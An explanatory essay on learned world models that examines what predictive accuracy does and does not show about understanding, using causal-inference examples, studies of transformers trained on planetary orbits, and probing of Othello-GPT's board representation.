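# Learned world models as implicit models of physics and agent behaviour: what predictive accuracy does and does not show

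## What a learned world model is, and what accurate prediction leaves open

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action that someone takes in it. The environment can be a physical scene, a board game, the atmosphere or a street with other drivers. Engineers train these networks on recordings and use them to forecast, to generate interactive video, to test self-driving software in simulation, and to let robots try out actions before taking them. Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?* uses "world" to mean only the environment in which the model operates, such as a warehouse or a video game.

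Many of these models predict well, and their developers often describe them as understanding physics or the world, which accurate prediction alone does not show. A network can predict correctly because it has learned the mechanism that produces events, or because it has learned something that was merely correlated with that mechanism in the recordings. Both kinds of network get the same score on more recordings of the same sort, but the second becomes less accurate when circumstances change and the correlation no longer holds.

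### State, latents, rollouts and probes

Suppose a camera stands beside a kitchen table and films people sliding mugs across it. From ten thousand of these films a network learns to predict the next frame, given the frames so far and the strength of each push. Write o for an observation (here, one frame) and a for an action (here, a push). The model then estimates

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ),

the probability of each possible next observation, given everything observed and done up to time t. Yunzhu Li, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gave Live Science the short version: a world model is any system capable of "action-conditioned future prediction". Where nobody acts on the environment, as in most weather forecasting, the action terms drop out.

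The state of the environment is the set of facts that, together with any actions taken, determine what can happen next or how likely it is. For the mug, these include its position, speed and weight, and how slippery the table is. The camera captures only some of these facts. A single frame does not show speed, and no frame shows the inside of an opaque mug. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for acting on incomplete information. A hidden state sₜ changes according to a rule P\*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives only an observation oₜ, which depends on the state through a second rule, O(oₜ | sₜ). Builders of world models hope that a network given only observations and actions will learn to track the hidden state.

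The network compresses each frame of perhaps a million pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent. Some models turn the latent back into pixels at every step. Others predict the next latent directly without redrawing the scene, which saves computation and lets the network ignore details such as the flicker of the kitchen light. Yunzhu Li pointed out that people find these predictions much harder to inspect because they can't look at them.

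To predict more than one frame ahead, the model performs a rollout. It uses its own predicted frame as input in place of a filmed one, predicts the frame after that, and continues until the mug stops or goes over the edge. Any errors in a predicted frame are also fed back in, so they can grow.

The usual measure of success is held-out accuracy. The researchers keep back, say, a thousand of the films, train the network on the rest, and score it on those thousand. The held-out films still come from the training distribution, so they show the same kitchen, the same mugs and the same habits in the people pushing them.

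A probe tests what information a network's latent z carries. To probe for speed, someone measures the mug's true speed in many frames, collects z for each frame, and fits a simple formula, often a linear one such as speed ≈ w·z + b. If the formula also works on frames it wasn't fitted to, z carries information about speed.

### From Craik's small-scale model to Genie 4

In 1943 the British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the brain holds a small-scale model of external reality, which people use to rehearse events before they act. He required such a model to work in the same way as the process it imitated, at least in the respects that mattered, and not just to produce correct outputs. Around 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this idea into an algorithm called Dyna, which combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop, according to *A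 Definition and Roadmap for World Models*.

The current use of "world model" goes back to *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. One of their networks compressed each frame of a simple video game into a latent, another predicted the next latent from the current one and the action, and a small controller chose the actions. 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, emphasizes that the agent could practise in a "dream" generated by its own model, so it did not have to make every mistake in the real game.

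Google DeepMind's Genie models are among the most prominent descendants. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turns a single image into a 3D environment that a person or an AI agent can explore with keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced its successor, Genie 3, which generates worlds from text at 24 frames per second and keeps them largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. They define world models as systems that "use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it", and they credit the company's video generators, Veo 2 and Veo 3, with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics". They also report that inaccuracies tend to accumulate when a model generates an environment frame by frame, which makes the task harder than generating a whole video at once.

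Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. In its announcement, quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, the company calls understanding and simulating the world "a crucial aspect of building AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* advertises abilities that include colliding objects, flowing water and "plausible cause-and-effect sequences". Those sequences are partly the work of a different system, the Gemini language model, which interprets the user's prompts and plans what should happen as the simulated world changes. The company acknowledges that visual details and the permanence of objects can drift as a simulation runs on, and that complex interactions among several independent agents remain an unsolved research problem.

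The self-driving company Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3 to produce the camera and lidar readings its cars would receive (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Waymo attributes to Genie "immense world knowledge", gained from a very large and varied set of videos, and says this lets its engineers simulate events its fleet has never met, such as a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. AMI Labs, the start-up chaired by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, takes the other technical route. Its *Real World. Real Intelligence* sets out the company's aim of building systems that "understand the real world" by predicting in latent space and leaving out what is unpredictable. A university institute in Abu Dhabi released an open-source model, PAN 2, in November 2026. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes it in similar terms, as predicting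 what may happen next "based on its understanding of the laws governing physics, time and space".

These statements are hard to assess because Waymo's post contains no accuracy figures and the AMI Labs page gives aims but no results. The field also has no agreed standard for evaluation. 科技日报 notes that language models have well-known shared exams, whereas judging whether a generated video looks right is subjective, and judging whether a model grasps physics is harder still. The newspaper cites a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence survey of 102 public benchmarks in robotics, driving, world models and neighbouring areas, which found that the tests were fragmented and that some of their builders also competed on them.

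### Four claims that people run together

When someone says a world model has understanding, they may be making any of at least four different claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The plainest is accuracy: the model predicts well. Held-out recordings can settle this for the training distribution, and they settle nothing else directly.

Another is encoding, the claim that the model's internal activity carries the state. Suppose the white mugs in the kitchen always held tea and the blue ones were always empty. A full mug is heavier, so the same shove sends it less far. One network might estimate each mug's weight from the way it begins to move. Another might use colour, a shortcut that works on the training distribution without tracking the mechanism. Both would predict the sliding distance equally well on held-out films. A probe for weight would also succeed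 on both networks, because colour predicts weight in this kitchen. The probe would be informative only on films that break this pattern, such as one of a full blue mug.

Even a sound probing result doesn't show whether the network uses the information it encodes. Two successive frames of raw video already contain the mug's speed, so a probe might recover speed from a network that passes the pixels along but ignores the motion when it predicts the next frame. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether the predictions depend on the encoded state, and in the right way. They can alter the latent so that the probe reads twice the speed, and check how far the predicted mug travels. With ordinary sliding friction, it should go about four times as far, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A prediction of twice the distance would mean that the network uses speed but uses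 it wrongly. Alternatively, researchers can leave the network unchanged and give it a minimal pair, two videos that differ in one respect that should affect the prediction.

Another claim, reuse, is that the state can help answer questions the model was not trained on, such as which of two mugs is heavier or how hard a robot should push one to leave it ten centimetres from the edge. A network might handle weight correctly when it predicts the next frame but represent it in a form that no planner or question-answering system can use.

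Failures on these four counts look different in practice. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that a model may infer a compact state good enough for making decisions yet render ugly pictures, while a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures yet be unreliable for control because it loses track of hidden state or of what actions do. The drift that Google DeepMind reports in Genie 4 fits the second case. Even if each frame is convincing, a mug that has changed by the time the camera swings back to it suggests that the model probably did not keep track of the mug's state while it was out of view.

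Researchers disagree about which of the four a world model needs. The Shanghai team holds that understanding should come first, with prediction used to test and refine it. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a more practical view in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works that has not yet been peer reviewed. They judge a model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible, and list four capabilities that take a system beyond generic prediction: rollout, sensitivity to interventions, consistency with the constraints of the domain, and use in a closed loop, where the model's output affects what happens next. All of these concern what the model does, so in principle they can be tested without examining the system's internals. That is a reasonable standard for a tool in a familiar setting, but evidence about the internals is more useful for judging whether the tool will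 keep working in an unfamiliar one.

### Why the data cannot choose between some models

Philosophers of science call it underdetermination when the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. For learned models, this problem has an exact form that an example with only two variables can show.

Let A and B each take the value 0 or 1. They are equal in every record, and each value occurs half the time. In one model, a fair coin sets A, and A causes B to take the same value. In another, a hidden fair coin sets both, and A has no effect on B. Anyone who observes A can predict B perfectly under either model. More records, including held-out ones, cannot distinguish between the models, because both imply the same distribution of records.

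The two cases differ when someone sets A to 1 by hand. If A causes B, then B will be 1 with probability 1. If the hidden coin sets B, then setting A does not affect the coin, and B will be 1 with probability 0.5.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels, and the example has a question at each level. Observational questions are about what we can infer about one variable from the value of another, written P(B | A). Interventional questions are about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, which Pearl writes P(B | do(A)). Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular past episode had something been different.

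| Question | If A causes B | If a hidden coin sets both |
|---|---|---|
| An observer sees A = 1. How likely is B = 1? | 1 | 1 |
| Someone sets A to 1. How likely is B = 1? | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B were both 1. Had someone set A to 0, how likely is it that B would have been 1? | 0 | 1 |

Experiments would distinguish these two models, but they cannot distinguish some models that disagree about what would have happened in a particular trial. Suppose a researcher sets A by hand thousands of times, and B comes out 1 in half of the trials whichever value A has. One possibility is that A has no effect on B, which is determined by its own coin flip. Another is that a hidden coin flip in each trial determines whether B copies A or takes the opposite value. Both accounts predict that B will be 1 half the time under every setting of A. But they disagree about what would have happened if A had been 0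 in a trial where A and B were both 1. On the first account, B would still have been 1. On the second, the coin must have made B copy A, so B would have been 0.

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard (2022) proved the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, knowing all the answers at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next level up. The exceptions have measure zero, like a line in a plane.

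With outside assumptions about which variables influence which, a modeller can often calculate the effect of an intervention from observations alone. Control over how the actions were chosen also helps, which matters for world models because their training data often include actions. Yunzhu Li told Live Science that video generators such as OpenAI's Sora are not true world models because they learn from video without action labels and so cannot predict what a different action would have led to. His requirement is sensible, but action labels alone do not enable a model to predict the effects of interventions.

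To see why, suppose all the mugs in the kitchen are opaque and the same colour. The people at the table know which ones they have filled, but the camera does not record it. They nudge the full mugs and shove the empty ones, so in the films a hard shove never spills anything. A network that learns P(spill | hard shove) = 0 will be right about every held-out film. But if the same network controls a robot that shoves mugs without knowing what they contain, the robot will spill tea, because P(spill | do(hard shove)) is well above zero. If the people had decided by coin toss how hard to push, the two probabilities would have matched.

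The developers use "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. In the abstract for a keynote on *Genie 3* at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, users "model counterfactuals" by typing text prompts that change the simulated world. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also call "what if" scenarios counterfactual. Changing the weather and generating what follows is a simulated intervention. Waymo comes closer to Pearl's sense when it proposes asking whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding in a particular situation. An answer would have to hold fixed the particulars of that occasion, such as how attentive the other driver was, and Pearl gave a three-step procedure for doing this. Generating a realistic video of the car driving on does not by itself carry out that procedure.

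### What accuracy does establish

A network's accuracy rules out the possibility that it relies only on a method that predicts less well. If colour alone predicts the mug's stopping point to within five centimetres, and the network predicts it to within one, then the network must be using more than colour. Even 99 per cent accuracy therefore shows little about how a network makes its predictions unless we also know how accurate the best available shortcut would be.

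Suppose, in the coin example, that the hidden coin sets B exactly but sets A correctly only 99 times in 100. The rule "B equals A" now errs detectably in one record in a hundred, but it still scores 99 per cent on held-out data. When someone sets A by hand, the rule is right only half the time. An average over typical cases can therefore hide a mistake about the mechanism that shows up in only one per cent of them. A researcher will learn more by looking only at the rare records where A and B differ than by adding another million ordinary ones.

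The test sample also limits what accurate prediction shows. If a network predicts all of 1,000 held-out pushes correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on pushes from that kitchen is below about 3 in 1,000. This bound does not apply to other kitchens. Even in the same kitchen, the network could still fail every time on a kind of push that occurs once in five thousand films.

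We can infer something about a network's internals from its predictive accuracy. Suppose the latest frames of two films look identical, but a mug is moving in one film and at rest in the other. Their futures differ, so a network that predicts both correctly must have some internal difference between the two cases by the time it produces its output. Perfect prediction requires a network to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures within the training distribution. This gives some support to the hope that learning to predict will force a network to learn how things work. However, the network needs only the distinctions that affect its predictions on the training distribution, and it need not store them as anything resembling speed or weight.

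More varied training data rule out more shortcuts. Colour stops predicting weight once the films come from a thousand kitchens, and a shortcut that still works in all of them has to resemble the mechanism fairly closely. The Shanghai team claims that, for a fixed architecture and computing budget, the diversity of the training data limits how well a model can generalise. The team also concedes that the most important events, such as rare faults and safety-critical failures, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Waymo's tornado is an example. Genie's video training may well have included tornadoes, but if Waymo's fleet has never met one, Waymo has no sensor recordings of its own to compare with the lidar readings that the model generates. The result then depends on which of the models that fit the training data the network has learned, and so on its inductive bias, the kind of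 function a learner tends towards when the data fit more than one.

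## Planetary orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits in the early 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, so accuracy alone can't show which of them, if either, a network resembles. Researchers who simulate the orbits know each planet's true state at every moment and can check a network against it.

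### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

According to Kepler, each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet speeds up as it gets closer to the Sun. The square of the orbital period T is proportional to the cube of a, which is half the ellipse's long axis. An astronomer can use these rules to find a planet's position on a given date by fitting an ellipse to past sightings and calculating where on it the planet will be.

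Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Dividing by the planet's own mass gives its acceleration towards the star, Gm₂/r². To predict the orbit, an astronomer starts from the planet's position and velocity, calculates the acceleration, moves the planet forward by a short time step, and repeats. The calculation needs no record of the earlier path. Two successive positions are enough to start it, since they give the velocity.

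For a circular orbit, Newton's law of gravitation can be derived from Kepler's third law in two steps. A planet of mass m₁ circling a star of mass m₂ at radius R with period T needs a force F = 4π²m₁R/T² to stay in orbit. Kepler's third law gives T² = 4π²R³/(Gm₂), and substituting this for T² leaves F = Gm₁m₂/R². *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws* (2026) automates this derivation with symbolic regression, which searches combinations of variables and operations for a short formula that fits the data. The search found Kepler's third law in data from the Solar System and other planetary systems, then combined it with the formula for circular motion to reach the law of gravitation. But the researchers supplied the force values, which they had calculated from the motion using Newton's second law, so the program did not have to derive the concept of force.

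### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated sequences, each showing a different solar system with one to ten planets. Successive snapshots were either a week or six months apart. The researchers divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, like a word in a sentence. The network learned to predict the next token.

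On held-out solar systems, the transformer's R² (the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect) was above 0.9999. But planets move little between snapshots, so even a rule that ignores motion does well. One step ahead, predicting that the planet stays where it was gave a mean squared error of 1.16 × 10⁻⁴, 99.8 per cent lower than the 7.53 × 10⁻² from always guessing the orbit's average position. The transformer's error was 1.90 × 10⁻⁸, some 6,000 times smaller than that rule's, and a hundred steps ahead it was still roughly 1,000 times smaller. This rules out crude shortcuts, but the transformer could still be using Kepler's method.

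### Testing how the network extrapolates

To look beyond accuracy, Vafa and colleagues start from David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose an unknown rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, and a learner has seen three of the answers. Two of the 16 possible rules fit those answers, and they differ on the fourth input. If all rules are equally likely, no method of guessing the fourth answer is better than a coin toss. A learner can do better only when the true rule is of a kind it favours. This preference is called its inductive bias. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on the Newtonian state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

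They call their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's internal activity. It examines what the network learns when someone teaches it something new:

1. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the state. For orbits, it is a randomly weighted sum of six numbers: the two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity.
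2. They calculate this quantity for 100 points from different sequences and fine-tune a copy of the transformer on them, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. The fine-tuned copy predicts the quantity for orbits outside those 100.
4. They repeat this with 100 datasets, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. They give the same tasks to an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input.
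6. They check whether the transformer and the oracle treat the same pairs of inputs as alike.

Write m_D(x) for the prediction that a copy fine-tuned on dataset D makes for input x. For orbits, the likeness of two inputs is

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E_D[(m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²],

the average squared gap between their predictions over all the datasets, with a minus sign so that higher means more alike. If two inputs have nearly the same state, their predictions should nearly match whatever quantity the researchers invented, because the quantity depends on nothing else. The predictions needn't be correct, since 100 points leave more than one rule open.

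If the transformer extrapolated as the oracle does, its likeness scores plotted against the oracle's would follow a 45-degree line. They were far from it. The transformer made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness in networks trained on the board game Othello.

### Force vectors and five formulas

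In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors for the eight planets of our Solar System, giving it the true vector at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the rest poorly. The oracle, which here averaged the forces at the two labelled points whose true states were closest, did well with the same number of labels.

They then fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated two-body systems and ran a symbolic regression on its predictions for another 1,000. The search could use addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. They ran it on five samples of the predictions, each of which they call a galaxy:

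| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The same search returned Newton's law all five times when given the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

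That conclusion is too strong. The paper's appendix explains that each "galaxy" is a random draw of 1,000 points from one test set, and that all the predictions came from a single fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. It seems more likely that the predictions followed no simple pattern in m₁, m₂ and r, so the search found a different poor fit each time. The formulas support this. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the formula for sample 2 is nearly constant at about 0.54. The formulas for samples 3 and 4 include the sine of numbers that run into the millions, which gives something close to random noise.

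*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) recommends testing any formula from symbolic regression in held-out regimes and limiting cases, and checking that its units are consistent. One limiting case here is a very distant planet, on which the force should approach zero. None of the five formulas gives that result, and three don't include distance at all. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned network was not using Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the network was using these five formulas instead.

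Language models are a different case because their training text covers Newtonian physics. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's path with ten force values, without saying what the values represented, and most of the predictions were poor. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), language-model agents investigate simulated universes with altered physics. One agent correctly worked out that gravity in its universe weakened as 1/r, but it missed a constant northward pull on every body and scored 4 out of 10 for its explanation.

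### Whether the inputs reveal a planet's mass

Newton's formula for the force includes the planet's own mass, which the transformer may not have been able to infer from the orbits. The simulation leaves out the pulls between planets, so a heavy planet doesn't disturb its neighbours. If the star stays still, the planet's mass cancels out of the equation for its acceleration. If the star is free to move, the orbit depends on the sum m₁ + m₂, and the planet's motion around the star isn't enough to determine each mass separately.

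Only the star's small wobble would distinguish the two masses. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 AU, a third of the width of one bin (100/7,000 ≈ 0.014 AU), and the Earth moves it by less than a thousandth of a bin. The wobble, if the simulation includes it, would be at most about six bins, for the heaviest planet the simulation allows on the widest orbit around the lightest star. Vafa and colleagues describe the star's movements as negligible. So for nearly all their planets, the inputs don't contain the planet's mass.

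This matters most for the five formulas. The planets' masses vary by a factor of 10,000, so much of the variation in force comes from a number that the transformer wasn't given but the oracle was. To compensate, the researchers added two labelled points from each test orbit to the fine-tuning data. Since F × r² is constant along an orbit, someone who knows the law can work out the rest from one labelled point. But the network had to memorise a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits, so the task tests storage as much as physics.

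The objection doesn't apply to the force-vector test. In that test, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length 1, which cancels both masses. The rescaled force depends only on the direction of the star and the ratio (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's closest distance to the star. Both follow from the positions, but the transformer still failed the test.

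Vafa and colleagues also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses each, with positions measured from the centre of mass. In this frame, each body's distance from the centre is inversely proportional to its mass, so the positions reveal the mass ratio. The results were nearly identical, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r). This force does weaken with distance, but far too quickly. Between 10 and 20 AU it falls by a factor of about 22,000, compared with 4 under Newton's law. However, such light bodies move slowly, so the weekly sequences show very little of the force's effect. A pair 20 AU apart with a combined mass of 0.01 solar masses shifts by about a fifth of a bin in a week. The mass objection therefore weakens the evidence from the five formulas but not the wider finding of poor extrapolation.

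### What Liu and colleagues changed

A program that searches for laws can recover the law of gravity from orbital data. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) applies symbolic methods to the paths of 308 bodies orbiting the Sun, and the inverse-square law outperforms the alternatives on the 31 bodies held back for testing. A transformer trained on prediction is not instructed to look for laws. In *From Kepler to Newton* (ICML 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues set out to find what such a model lacks.

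Liu and colleagues first blame the use of 7,000 separate tokens for the coordinate bins. Each bin starts training as a random list of 768 numbers, which doesn't indicate that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 12, so the network must learn the whole number line from examples. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the learned lists in the transformer that Vafa's team had released, and recovered the true coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit as the lists represent it, they got four fuzzy clouds of points.

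In smaller experiments on sine waves, they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With very large datasets the gains slowed, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more than enlarging the network.

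Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because computing a 1/r² force requires the distance r. However, the poor map doesn't show that the transformer lacked access to accurate positions.

The probe covers only the lists at the network's input, and later layers can compute a position that those lists represent badly. The network did predict the right bin almost every time. Unrelated tokens make the geometry harder to learn, but not impossible.

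*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports a similar effect in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. A transformer that received the grid as one line of tokens ran the game correctly in 39.1 per cent of rollouts. It ran every rollout correctly when given position labels that marked both rows and columns, with no change to its parameters.

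The simplest remedy for orbits is to give the network coordinates as continuous numbers instead of tokens. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to rollouts, in which small errors in continuous coordinates feed into later predictions and grow until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat tokens at every dataset size they tried.

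Making the network resemble Newton's method also required changing its context length, the number of past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and fitted linear probes for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes and the direction of its closest point to the star.

| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
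|---|---|---|
| R² for reading the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for reading the ellipse's parameters | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Prediction error | larger | smaller |

Between these extremes, longer contexts made the networks steadily more Keplerian and less Newtonian.

### Why the less Newtonian network predicts better

In this experiment, the network that better encodes the force makes less accurate predictions, so choosing between the two networks by held-out accuracy would select the one that fits ellipses.

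A network given two positions has to get the velocity from their difference, which magnifies errors in the positions. Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2, in units where a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has speed 1. An error of 0.01 in each position therefore becomes an error of about 0.07 in the velocity, or 7 per cent of that planet's speed. An ellipse stays the same throughout the orbit, so a network given 100 positions can average the errors out. But that network also has fifty times as much data, and astronomers who fit a Newtonian orbit to 100 sightings get the same benefit, so the comparison doesn't show that Newton's method predicts worse in general.

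The figure of 0.999 also needs care. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration.

The acceleration can be written as a weighted sum of the next, current and previous positions. A network that takes in two positions and accurately predicts the next already holds all three, so a linear probe can recover the components of the force almost automatically, as in the earlier example, where a probe can read a mug's speed from two frames of raw video. The strength of the force is not a weighted sum of positions, so the fact that a probe can recover it too is better evidence that the network computes something like 1/r². Liu and colleagues did not test whether altering the encoded force would bend the predicted path accordingly.

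Their simulated orbits are also easier for a Newtonian method than the originals. They fix GM, the constant G times the star's mass M, at 1, so every star has the same mass and the acceleration depends on position alone. In Vafa's data the stars range from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a network would need at least three positions to infer the star's mass.

The time steps also differ. An orbit in Liu's data spans roughly 11 to 89 steps. Half of Vafa's sequences have six-month steps, in which the Earth covers half its orbit, so applying Newton's laws would take many small steps within each prediction. The other half have weekly steps, and rounding positions to bins obscures the effect of gravity over a single step. In a week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth about one bin from a straight path, and Saturn only about a ninetieth of a bin. Such data favour predicting from a long stretch of the path,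 which is similar to what Kepler did.

### Whether an ellipse-fitter is wrong

For one planet and one star, Kepler's ellipses follow exactly from Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a chosen time. A network that had learned to fit and continue ellipses would therefore have correctly learned the rule that produced those data.

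The two descriptions also share much of their content. When the star's mass is known, the planet's position and velocity at any moment determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and vice versa. The descriptions lead to different predictions when something that had always stayed fixed changes.

If a collision suddenly changes the planet's velocity, a network that uses two positions gets the collision itself wrong but recovers once it has two positions from the new path. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions will mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions drop out of its context, unless it has learned to discard them. If instead the star loses half its mass while the planet is on a circular orbit, Newton's law implies that the planet is now moving at exactly escape speed and never returns, but a network that fits an ellipse would predict that it keeps circling.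 Liu's two-position network would also get this wrong, because the star's mass never varied in its training and it learned only the acceleration around that star, which is much narrower than the law of gravitation.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform far better in unfamiliar situations than one that fits ellipses, but they did not test this. An ellipse-fitter therefore applies to fewer situations than Newton's law, but it isn't wrong. The network they call Newtonian is also more limited than the law, though to a lesser degree.

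### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

The two papers seem to contradict each other partly because they use different tests, and a network could pass either one and fail the other. Vafa and colleagues test whether a network reuses what it learned, by checking how it extrapolates after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues leave the network unchanged and use a linear probe to test what it encodes.

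Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on one network. They repeated Vafa's orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer and tested it on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. A linear probe on the unchanged network predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 24.5 per cent. The same probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the network had computed part of what the probe needed. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network had already encoded the physics and that fine-tuning destroyed it. The later layers changed most, and speed and distance became harder to read from them.

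This counts against the view that the transformer had learned nothing about force, and against the view that the 7,000 tokens made it impossible. But the comparison favours the probe. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 orbits for training it, while Vafa's transformer had to extrapolate from very few labels. Internò and colleagues also list a fine-tuning learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, of 0.001, whereas Vafa and colleagues tried rates up to 0.0005 and settled on 0.0002. A rate five times higher could damage the network in ways the original procedure did not.

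Fine-tuning can also lead researchers to overestimate what a network already knew. Internò and colleagues tested a simulated supernova that the networks predicted badly. The average error was about 140 per cent with the linear probe and 18.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network had apparently learned the new task from its labels, so success after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the network had the knowledge beforehand.

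Vafa's result still matters despite both problems, because engineers usually adapt a trained network by fine-tuning it, and the network can't reuse the encoded force if fine-tuning erases it. A gentler method of adaptation might succeed, though. When Internò and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, they got a correlation of 0.65, between the two extremes.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied what helps a network forecast. They kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of about the same size, but trained some versions to output a physical quantity alongside the next position. Training on angular momentum improved the forecasts, even though the network didn't use its angular-momentum readout when generating them. A planet's angular momentum stays constant along its orbit, which is the modern form of Kepler's equal-areas rule, so this result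 fits Liu's finding that quantities describing the whole orbit are useful for prediction. Christou and colleagues also warn that a better readout of a physical quantity, or a better estimate of the acceleration at one moment, does not necessarily make long rollouts more reliable.

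## Othello and Manhattan streets: recovering the hidden board and map

Board games are a cleaner test than orbits because a list of moves determines the whole state of the game, with no rounding or hidden masses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello to test whether a network given only lists of moves would learn to keep track of the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but a reader has to work through the flips to find out who holds each one.

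### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where players can place a disc. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that the discs have two colours. On held-out games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four opening moves. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still 0.02 per cent.

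They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, only slightly fewer than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute more complicated functions, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then m × t (1 for black, −1 for white), and no weighted sum of m and t equals their product. When Nanda and colleagues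 fitted linear probes for mine, yours and empty, accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

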